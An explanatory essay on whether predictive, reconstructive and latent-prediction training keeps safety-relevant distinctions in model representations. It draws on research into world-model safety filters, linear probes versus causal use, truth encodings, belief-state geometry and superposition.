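# Whether predictive and reconstructive training preserves safety-relevant distinctions

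## Predictive training, representations and what it means to keep a distinction

Many AI models learn by prediction. Training adjusts a language model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the next word of a text. A robot's world model, which simulates the results of actions, is trained in much the same way to predict its own next internal state. In the process, each model learns to turn its inputs into internal representations, which engineers then reuse for other jobs, such as deciding whether a request or a planned movement is dangerous. Nothing in the training goal refers to danger, so it is an open question whether the representations keep dangerous cases apart from harmless ones. If two cases have the same representation, no safety check built on the representations can tell them apart.

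*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) constructs pairs of scenes in a simulated maze that show the problem on a small scale. In both scenes of a pair, a ball has the same position and velocity and receives the same push. Only the position of an orange block differs, so the ball hits the block in one scene and rolls clear in the other. The camera image shows the block in both scenes. The question is whether a model trained only to predict must give the two scenes different codes.

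Predictive and reconstructive training does not necessarily preserve safety-relevant distinctions. It pushes a model to encode a difference in its representations only if leaving that difference out raises the training loss. Otherwise the difference may survive or disappear by accident. Common losses vary considerably in what they penalise.

### What each training loss scores

The language models behind chatbots start out on next-token cross-entropy, where a token is a word or a fragment of one:

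loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next in the text and p is the probability the model gave it. Training averages this loss over a huge number of positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so confident errors add much more to the average. Two passages can differ in how dangerous they are and still be likely to continue in almost the same way for the next few words. Over those words, the loss does not penalise a model for treating the passages alike.

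Masked prediction hides a random set M of tokens and trains a model to predict them from the visible ones. The loss is the sum of −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) over i in M. Google trained its text encoder BERT this way, with context on both sides of each hidden token. The same method works on image patches, often with squared error instead of negative log-probability.

A reconstruction objective covers the whole input. An encoder E compresses an input x into a code, a decoder D rebuilds x from the code, and the loss is the squared difference between the two:

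loss = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA* that this objective guards against empty codes, because the model must reconstruct the input from them. But a code much smaller than the image must still leave something out, and squared error gives a pixel of the orange block the same weight as a pixel of bare wall.

Latent prediction does away with the decoder. It is the method of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), and Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, write it for robots. In simplified form, with an observation yₜ, an action aₜ and a predictor P:

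loss = ‖P(E(yₜ), aₜ) − E(yₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

The squared term compares the predicted code of the next observation with its actual code. On its own, it can be reduced to zero by a useless solution in which E maps every observation to the same vector c and the predictor always outputs c. Researchers call this collapse, and it also has a partial form in which the codes shrink into a few dimensions. The term R, with weight λ, is meant to prevent collapse. Balestriero and LeCun's version of R, called SIGReg, projects a batch of codes onto many random directions and penalises any projection that departs from a standard bell curve. Its target is a cloud of codes spread equally in every direction. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that SIGReg misses this target in practice, and also argues that the target conflicts with the prediction term.

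Even a perfect distribution of codes would settle little about hazards, because it guarantees that the codes vary but doesn't determine what they vary with. Toso and colleagues prove that, for some linear systems, an encoder can minimize the loss while discarding every unstable direction, meaning every direction in which a small disturbance grows unless corrected. In text or pixel prediction, the target is fixed and lies outside the model, but in latent prediction the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. An encoder that omits a feature from both therefore incurs no prediction error for the omission.

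### Two states, one code

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes from an input. For an encoder, it is the output z = E(x); in a language model, it is usually the activations at one layer and one token position. The fibre of z is the set of inputs or states that share the representation z, written E⁻¹(z) = {x : E(x) = z}.

Suppose the two maze scenes lie on the same fibre, so they share a code z. A classifier built on the code is some function r(z, a) of that code and the proposed action a. Since both are the same in the two scenes, the classifier gives the same verdict for each. The correct verdicts differ, so it must be wrong about one of them, and a deeper classifier or more training data would not fix this. If a fraction q of the cases on a fibre is unsafe, no classifier built on the code can have an error rate there below the smaller of q and 1 −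 q. A designer can still choose which mistake the classifier makes, and will normally prefer that it refuse both pushes, even though the robot will then refuse some safe movements.

Watching how the code changes over time can fail to reveal whether a state is safe. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so states on the same vertical line in the plane share a code. Safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ for a positive constant ℓ, and a state is unsafe when h is negative. The hidden coordinate x₂ grows exponentially and has no effect on x₁. For example, suppose ℓ = 1, x₂ grows at rate 1, and two trajectories start at (0, 0) and (0, 0.01) with no control input. On the first, h stays at 1. On the second, x₂ = 0.01eᵗ passes 1 after about 4.6 units of time, when h becomes negative and keeps falling. The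 code is 0 throughout both trajectories, so a model that always predicts 0 makes no errors. A monitor that sees only codes and actions therefore cannot detect the failure, and low prediction error is not evidence of safety.

The result depends on the hidden coordinate x₂ being unstable and not affecting x₁, and on h falling without limit as x₂ grows. If x₂ affected x₁, an observer could infer x₂ from how the code changes over time. If safety were h = 1 − x₁, the encoder could discard x₂ without losing any information about safety. Encoders are meant to discard information, but the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) places the limit of acceptable compression at the point where it discards information needed to predict a hazard. The survey notes that a code can cross this limit and still be good enough for image reconstruction or average reward.

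### Missing from the observation, or dropped by the encoder

Information theory offers a measure of how much a code retains about a label. Let Y be the label, hazard or safe. Its entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) expresses the uncertainty about it, which is one bit when both values are equally likely. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the code Z. Mutual information is the reduction:

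I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

In a collection of maze pairs, half the scenes are hazards, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the hazard label Y. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is 0 if the code Z merges the two scenes of every pair, because all of that uncertainty remains, and 1 bit if Z always determines the label.

If an encoder computes Z from the observation X alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X), where Y is the hazard. The encoder can preserve or lose the information X carries about the hazard, but it cannot add any.

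When an encoded representation lacks a hazard, the remedy depends on whether the information was missing from the observation or lost in the encoder. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with wax above 72 °C counting as a failure. Encoded images from an ordinary colour camera accounted for about 22% of the uncertainty about the failure label, compared with 80% for an infrared camera. Both figures are lower bounds obtained from a simple classifier on the encoder's output, so the encoder may be responsible for some of the colour camera's shortfall. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the observation, because temperature hardly shows in a colour image until the wax visibly melts. An encoder cannot restore information that the observation lacks, so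 the remedy in that case is another sensor or another source of data. The same problem arises with text, since a model that receives the sentence "now add the white powder" cannot inspect the jar.

The block in the maze, by contrast, is plainly visible in the image, but the world model's encoder dropped it. A filter on the codes of this world model, which was trained without safety labels, separated none of 600 scene pairs. A filter on a second encoder, trained on hazard labels from the same observations, separated 86%.

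### Four claims about one distinction

"The model represents the hazard" can mean several things, and people often cite evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. The maze can illustrate all of them.

In the weakest sense, a model keeps a distinction if the distinction is *present* in its representation, meaning that some function of the representation, however complicated, recovers it. Language models almost always keep distinctions in this sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard random initialisation and gradient training, a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. Exceptions need special choices, such as rounding the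 numbers coarsely or giving two words the same embedding. "Mix the bleach with water" and "mix the bleach with ammonia" therefore get different representations whether or not training ever rewarded the difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about BERT: if no two of its representations coincide, they contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does.

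A distinction can be present in this sense but of little practical use. In the maze, the two codes of a typical pair did differ, but only by about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between codes for scenes from different pairs. A function that uses this gap to separate them exists in theory, but a classifier of ordinary precision will not find it.

It is more useful for the distinction to be *linearly readable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations recovers it on new data. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a score w·z + b, where z is the vector of activations and w and b are learned. Researchers usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that a random hazard scores higher than a random safe case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation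 gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare hazards are.

A simplified maze shows that a code can contain a distinction that no linear probe can read. Suppose the block is to the left or right of the ball (b = −1 or +1), the ball rolls left or right (d = −1 or +1), and a crash occurs exactly when b and d agree. A code that holds b and d contains all the information needed to predict a crash. But with a linear score w₁b + w₂d + c, the scores for the two crash cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two safe cases, so no threshold can put both crashes above both safe runs. If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a probe that can multiply b by d has an AUROC of 1.

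A later layer that computes the product bd would make the crash linearly readable, although by the data-processing inequality it adds no information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. The paper defines a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute, and processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the inequality because processing makes information that was already there more usable. Researchers still disagree about the related question of how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, which is right for estimating what information is present. Estimating what a simple downstream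 filter could detect requires a simple probe, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that nobody had properly formalised ease of extraction.

Suppose a linear probe on some richer code separates crashes from clear runs with an AUROC of 0.95. The direction it found may record harm itself, but it may just as easily record orange pixels close to the ball, which go together with crashes in this maze. Telling these apart requires scenes where only one is present, such as orange paint on the floor that the ball can roll over, or a grey block in its path. A probe that classifies the paint as a crash and the grey block as clear has picked up colour. Language offers many more such stand-ins, including vocabulary. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach a high score by memorising word identities.

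Finally, the planner may or may not *use* the distinction. Its activations could carry a clean hazard signal, and it could still choose the same push. Testing this requires changing the signal and observing the behaviour. One way is to remove the direction that a probe found. Another is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, so that z becomes z + αv, where α sets the strength. Often, v is the mean activation on hazard scenes minus the mean on safe ones. If adding v makes the planner brake on a clear path, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, the planner uses that direction.

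The results of such tests have repeatedly failed to match probe scores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this finding to 2021 experiments that deleted the probed information and measured the resulting drop in performance. In a recent example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed for nesting depth. On the harder versions of the task, the probe recovered depth with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. These models are tiny, and further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions do help steer attention, so the result does not show that the depth direction is unused.

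A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A poor probe score on a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use information about it.

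## When predicting the next token rewards tracking a hidden property

When a language model's representation leaves out a hidden property of a text, such as whether the writer is reliable or the scene is dangerous, the training loss rises only if that property helps predict later words. Information theory provides a measure of how much it helps. For one such property, truth, researchers have built an artificial language small enough that they can compare this measure with what a trained model learns.

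### The price of merging two contexts

Let C be the context (the text so far), N the next token, and Z the code that the model computes from C. With logarithms to base 2, losses come out in bits. The lowest average loss open to a predictor that sees only Z is the conditional entropy H(N | Z), while a predictor that sees the whole context can get down to H(N | C). The difference is the price of whatever the code leaves out:

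H(N | Z) − H(N | C) = I(N; C | Z)

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much C reveals about N beyond what Z reveals. It is zero exactly when all contexts with the same code have the same next-token probabilities. An optimal predictor can therefore give two contexts the same code if and only if their next-token probabilities match.

In a hypothetical example, two contexts are equally common, and an injury-related word comes next 10% of the time after the first and 2% of the time after the second. The other words keep the same relative proportions in both. A model that separates the contexts has an average loss of 0.305 bits on whether an injury-related word comes next. This is the mean of H₂(0.10) and H₂(0.02), where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. A model that merges the contexts can do no better than predict 6% for both,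 which gives a loss of H₂(0.06) = 0.327 bits. Merging therefore adds an average of 0.022 bits of loss per occurrence of either context. If both percentages were 2%, merging would add no loss, however dangerous the situation in the first context was.

Now let T be a property that the text never states, and let S be what the code already holds: topic, grammar, recent words. As long as the context bears on the next token only through S and T, adding T to the code saves at most

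I(N; T | S) = H(N | S) − H(N | S, T)

bits per token. The model has to infer T from the context, so it gets the full amount only where the context settles T. The condition on S matters just as much. A property may go together with particular later words and still save nothing, because the wording that the model already tracks predicts those words equally well.

### A small language in which truth pays

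Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activations, although the training loss has no term for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes an explanation called the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, which is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a passage that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can assign a higher probability to the second.

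The artificial language has only four-token sequences, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ the sequence is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise it is false, and the generator draws both attributes at random. The hidden property T is whether the sequence is true.

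Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict y′, which is one of K attributes. If the model can use T, its loss is zero on true sequences and log₂ K on false ones, where every attribute is equally likely, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ K. Without T, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/K and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/K. The gap between the two losses is the information T carries about y′. As K grows, this gap approaches H₂(ρ), the full uncertainty about T, because a random draw rarely picks the correct attribute and so y′ almost always reveals T.

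Using T saves 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, compared with a predictor that ignores whether y matched x. With 512 attributes, the number in the main experiments, the exact value at 99% is already 0.080. A predictor that uses the whole context optimally gains nothing more from T.

Ravfogel and colleagues also work out how a one-layer transformer collects this saving. In their simplest version every token has its own direction in activation space, and attention averages what the tokens contribute. Apart from a constant factor, x and y together contribute

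−α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x)) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

where e and u are a token's input and output directions, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, and the four coefficients are positive. The subject brings in its stored answer with a plus sign, and the observed answer comes in with a minus sign. If the two agree, they cancel at least in part, and so do the two subject terms. If they disagree, all four terms survive, and the squared length of the sum is greater by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. False pairs leave longer vectors.

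A linear probe cannot measure the length of an activation vector. For example, France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo are true pairs, while France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris are false ones. The vectors for the true pairs have the same sum as the vectors for the false pairs, because each country and each city occurs once in each sum. Any weighted sum of the activations therefore has the same average on the true pairs as on the false ones. The simplified maze had the same difficulty, because crashes depended on the block and the ball together.

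Normalisation makes it possible to separate true sequences from false ones with a threshold. Transformers rescale their activation vectors to a standard length. The vectors here contain a component that marks the token's position and, before rescaling, has the same size in true and false sequences. Dividing by the length shrinks this component more in the longer vector. If the squared length is 2 for a true sequence and 4 for a false one, a position component of 1 becomes 0.71 for the true sequence and 0.50 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. The same rescaling enlarges the scores of candidate answers after a true pair, so the model confidently predicts the stored answer for x′, and flattens the scores after a false pair.

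A fuller version of the model, with learned embeddings and attention, learned in two phases when 99% of its training sequences were true. Within the first 1,000 batches it memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute for x′ with near certainty even in false sequences. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. The model's misplaced confidence on false sequences fell at about the same time, as expected if the encoding lowers the loss. Raising ρ delayed the second phase. The phase still occurred at ρ = 0.999, where tracking truth reduces the loss by only 0.011 bits, but this model had almost nothing else to learn.

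At ρ = 1, tracking truth doesn't improve prediction, and the fully trained model never separated true from false. A version with fixed attention did separate them at ρ = 1, as a by-product of how it stored facts. So a model can learn a distinction without a predictive incentive, because of its architecture.

### How much real text pays

As a first step towards ordinary language, Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers of two to nine layers on pairs of simple factual sentences, both true or both false. They again found memorisation followed by a linear encoding of truth. This confirms that the account holds for real words and a standard architecture, but the researchers had paired the sentences by truth value themselves.

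The second step used existing models trained on web text. Llama-3-8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. A linear classifier on the middle and late layers separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Steering from false towards true at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after a false context, so the direction has some effect on behaviour. The sensitivity to false context fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also show it.

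Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a published training history, match the two phases less closely. The share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at step 143,000. Over the same period, the AUROC of a linear probe for whether the preceding context was true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The probe improved gradually as the model memorised facts, whereas the toy model changed suddenly after a long delay. The researchers also did not find that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. Large models may well have the same incentive as the toy model, but they probably use a different mechanism.

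To check whether natural text contains this co-occurrence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had coded 71,274 event mentions as certainly true or certainly false. Certainly false mentions make up 2.09% of the total. Two mentions from the same article are both false in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.044% if they were independent. When one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false roughly doubles, from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

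This doubling carries very little information. The figures imply that exactly one of the two mentions is false in 4.00% of pairs and neither is false in 95.91%, compared with 4.09% and 95.86% under independence. Summing p log₂(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p is the observed frequency and q is the frequency under independence, gives about 0.0003 bits per pair. The saving in the toy language at ρ = 0.99 is nearly 300 times larger. If the status of the first event is related to later words only through the status of the second, this one pair can contribute at most 0.0003 bits to predicting those words.

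A single pair understates the incentive, because a model can combine evidence from a whole document and use the result repeatedly. Suppose that half of all articles contain no false events and that in the other half 4.18% of events are false. The overall rate is then 2.09%, and both members of a pair are false in 0.087% of cases, close to the real figures. A reader who knew an article's type would save an average of 0.021 bits per event mention, about seventy times the gain from one earlier mention, or half a bit over an average article of about 24 mentions. A reader doesn't know the type at the start, but one false event reveals it, and nearly two thirds of articles of the second type contain one within 24 mentions. The headline or style may reveal it sooner. Half a bit is still very small compared with the total loss on a news article, and whether training leads a real model to track article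 type depends on how often the saving recurs and what else competes for the same capacity.

Factuality labels like these record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The strike did not take place" therefore contains an event labelled certainly false, even if the sentence is accurate. Some of the clustering may come from articles about cancelled or denied events, which would be little evidence about unreliable writers. The corpus only weakly supports the hypothesis about truth, but it gives an idea of how small such incentives can be in ordinary prose.

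### Differences that matter only later

Two contexts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the next token is the cycle's 0 or its 1. Both observers should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But after "01" the token after next is certainly 0, and after "10" it is 1 three times out of four. A model that merged the two contexts would predict the next token just as well but do worse on the one after it.

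The cycle is a simple hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The best an observer can do is to keep a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. On seeing token x, the observer updates the row of probabilities η to

η′ = ηM⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηM⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix M⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in one given state, emits x and moves to another. The denominator, where 1 is a column of ones, rescales the new probabilities to sum to one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines belief states without reference to any particular source. A summary of the past is a belief state if it gives all the same expectations about the future as the full history does. It therefore has to include any hidden cause that changes the future, however far ahead.

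Shai and colleagues hypothesise that next-token training makes a transformer compute belief states, and their experiments support this. A known theorem covers recurrent networks, which carry everything they retain about the past in a single state, but it does not extend to transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. Some later accounts present the claim as more settled than it is. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), for example, credits Shai and colleagues with showing that a transformer must represent the distribution over the entire future if it minimises next-token loss.

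In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states. The belief states for this source form a fractal in a triangle, and a linear map from the last layer's 64 activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map was not simply fitting the fractal to high-dimensional noise.

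A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities, which makes it the better test of whether models keep distinctions that matter only later. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next token. The researchers could recover them only by combining the activations of all layers, because no single layer, including the last, represented them well.

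Ordinary training happened to produce a linear encoding, but the loss doesn't require one, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

Those models were tiny, with sources of three to five hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in six open language models of up to nine billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov source and trained linear probes on the last quarter of the sequence. Across 40 sources, most of them new and so unlikely to be in the training data, the best probes reached R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled belief states recovered almost nothing. The researchers also replaced the activations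 along the directions the probes had found. Predictions stayed about as good as before when the new activations encoded the appropriate belief state and became much worse when they encoded an unrelated one, which suggests that the models use this information. However, on about half the sources in two of the four families, the smallest model predicted no better than a rule that uses only the latest token.

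These results show that large models can infer and track a hidden cause under very favourable conditions, with one source, a handful of states and thousands of tokens of evidence. Ordinary text involves an enormous number of hidden causes at once. Shai and colleagues note that the belief states for such text would need more dimensions than a model has, so a model must keep a compressed version. Their theory does not yet predict which differences that version keeps.

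### What the last layer has to encode

A second line of theory starts from concepts and asks whether next-token prediction recovers them. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y. A language model turns its last-layer representation f(x) into probabilities by taking its product with an output vector w(y) for each token. If the model has reached the true probabilities, then for any two tokens

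(w(y₁) − w(y₀)) · f(x) = log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x)

If there are as many independent equations of this kind as f(x) has dimensions, the next-token probabilities determine f(x) completely. Two contexts with the same next-token probabilities therefore have the same last-layer representation at the optimum. This agrees with the three-bit source, where distinctions that mattered for later tokens faded before the last layer. It is also consistent with the proof that trained transformers almost surely give different prompts different activations, because that proof concerns finite training, which never quite reaches the optimum. The activations for two such contexts can become very close without becoming identical.

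Under further conditions, Liu and colleagues derive that

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the context, and A and b are fixed. The representation is then a linear image of the model's uncertainty about the concepts. If two contexts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the step from one to the other always has the same direction, and a linear probe can read the concept. The result depends on several assumptions:

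| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Given the concepts, the next token does not depend on the context. | Something outside the list, such as a phrase that the text is repeating word for word, also shapes the prediction, and the derivation breaks at its first step. |
| The model has reached the true next-token probabilities. | A model can come close to the lowest loss and still lack a concept that rarely changes a prediction. |
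| The output vectors of enough tokens differ in independent directions. | Predictions leave some directions of f(x) undetermined, and these may hold anything or nothing. |
| Context and next token together nearly settle the concepts. | An error term remains that varies with the context and need not be linear. |
| Exchanging one next token for another barely shifts the probabilities of the concepts. | The same error term can stay large even where the text settles the concepts. |

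Liu and colleagues concede that the last assumption is hard to verify. It also weakens the conclusion, because the matrix A is built from the same shifts that the assumption requires to be small. As the shifts shrink, the contribution of the concepts shrinks along with the bound on the error, and the proof does not show that the error becomes small relative to that contribution. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why linear concepts are plausible than as a guarantee that any given concept will be represented linearly.

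The test on real models is encouraging but narrow. For 27 concepts, the researchers compared the direction a representation moves when the concept changes with the direction a linear classifier learns for it. In Llama and Pythia models, the two directions aligned much more closely for the same concept than for different ones. The concepts are mostly word forms and translations, such as a verb and its past tense, singular and plural, or English and French. All of them directly affect the choice of the next word, and none concerns harm. The theory also covers only the last layer, whereas probing studies often find concepts most clearly in the middle of the network.

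### Danger and broken norms

None of this work measured danger, so what follows is an inference from the theory. As with truth, next-token prediction rewards a model for tracking a safety-relevant distinction to the extent that the distinction helps predict later text beyond what the wording already reveals.

In much writing, tracking a hidden property helps a model predict what comes next. Accident reports and stories describe coughing and ambulances after someone mixes bleach with ammonia, but a clean floor after someone mixes bleach with water. Norm violations also affect later text, sometimes when the act itself looks innocent. Driving off in a friend's car looks the same with or without permission, but only doing it without permission leads to angry messages, apologies or a theft charge. A model that has picked up on the missing permission predicts those words better. Training should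 reward tracking danger itself most when the warning signs vary but the aftermath is similar. When a single word such as "poison" already predicts the aftermath, representing danger separately adds little.

Other hazards leave no trace in the text that follows. An old brochure recommending asbestos for the home continues the same way whether or not the boards are shedding fibres, so training only on such brochures would not reward a model for distinguishing the two cases. Court records and medical papers from later decades describe the consequences, but only for hazards that people recognised and wrote about. The loss also does not depend on severity, so a disaster and a minor accident count equally if tracking each one improves prediction of the following text by 0.02 bits.

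The condition also groups cases by the text that follows them, which may not match the harm. Text about an innocent person whom everyone blames may continue much like text about a guilty one, so a representation that helps prediction may track blame instead of wrongdoing. The truth experiments have a similar limitation, because a "true" attribute in the toy language is only the one that usually accompanies a subject in the training data.

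A safety filter also has to recognise a hazard before anyone is hurt, but the training loss doesn't require the model to recognise it that early. If the consequences come three paragraphs after the word "ammonia", a transformer can attend back to the word and work out the danger then. The activations at the word itself may therefore hold only part of the distinction. It is most likely to be missing from the last layer, which is used to predict the next token.

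## How data frequency and model capacity decide which features are represented cleanly

A model has far fewer dimensions than text has useful properties, so it can represent a property poorly even if that property helps predict later words. Training favours the properties that lower the loss most on average over the whole corpus. Rare properties, including many hazards, may share a direction with something common or get no direction at all.

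### Sharing dimensions

Researchers who study the insides of models use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a model can encode as a direction in its activations, such as "this passage is about cleaning". *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to analyse. The network squeezes a list x of n feature values into a code h with fewer than n dimensions and then rebuilds the list:

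h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The importance Iᵢ, which Elhage and colleagues chose by hand, weights the squared error on feature i. The closest equivalent of importance in a language model is how much a feature reduces the next-token loss.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

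Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The left-hand term shrinks as more features get a full-length direction. The right-hand term measures interference and grows as directions overlap. In this linear version, the benefit of overlap never outweighs the interference, so the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. The ReLU makes overlap worthwhile because it removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active.

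Suppose a single dimension has to serve two features, "cleaning" and "toxic fumes". Each is either 0 or 1, both have an importance of 1, and b is zero. Cleaning occurs in 20% of passages and fumes in 1%, independently of each other. The network has three simple options:

| Directions (cleaning, fumes) | What goes wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The network never registers fumes. | 0.01 |
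| (0, 1) | The network never registers cleaning. | 0.20 |
| (1, −1) | The network misses both features when they occur together. | 0.004 |

Sharing the dimension gives the lowest loss. But when a passage contains both features, they cancel and the code is 0, the same as for a passage with neither, so the code can't be used to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

However, toxic fumes are unlikely to be independent of cleaning. If 80% of the passages with fumes also involve cleaning, sharing gives a loss of 2 × 0.008 = 0.016. Dropping the fumes feature gives a loss of only 0.01, which is now the lowest of the three options. If errors on fumes counted ten times as much, dropping the feature would give a loss of 0.10 and sharing 0.088, so sharing would again be best. Whether the model represents a rare feature therefore depends on how rare it is, what it occurs with, and how much errors on it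 count.

In the 2022 experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks with two dimensions for five features stored more features when each was active less often. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

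In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave features different frequencies instead of different importances. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Under strong decay, only the most frequent features kept a direction, probably because rare features seldom produce updates that counteract the shrinking. When they reversed the decay to pull every direction towards full length, the network stored nearly every feature, but the directions overlapped. More frequent features tended to have longer directions. The squared overlap between directions was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions about halved the interference.

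Liu, Liu and Gore report that four families of open language models also show strong superposition. If so, a large model is more likely to represent a rare hazard with a noisy direction than to have no direction for it, and a wider model should represent it more cleanly. Both predictions are extrapolations from a network that has no transformer layers and reconstructs its input instead of predicting the next token.

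### How often a fact has to appear

The most detailed measurements of frequency in real language models concern facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 25 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

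o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the model's mid-layer activation vector for the subject ("Miles Davis"), and o is the final activation vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The matrix W describes how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples of the relation.

To test the map, the researchers used it to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, the edit should make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits succeeded. This test is stricter than a probe because the edit has to change the model's output.

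Merullo and colleagues then searched the roughly two trillion training tokens of two OLMo models, whose data is public, and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. For a third model, GPT-J, they took counts from an existing index of its training documents. The success rate of the edits correlated strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

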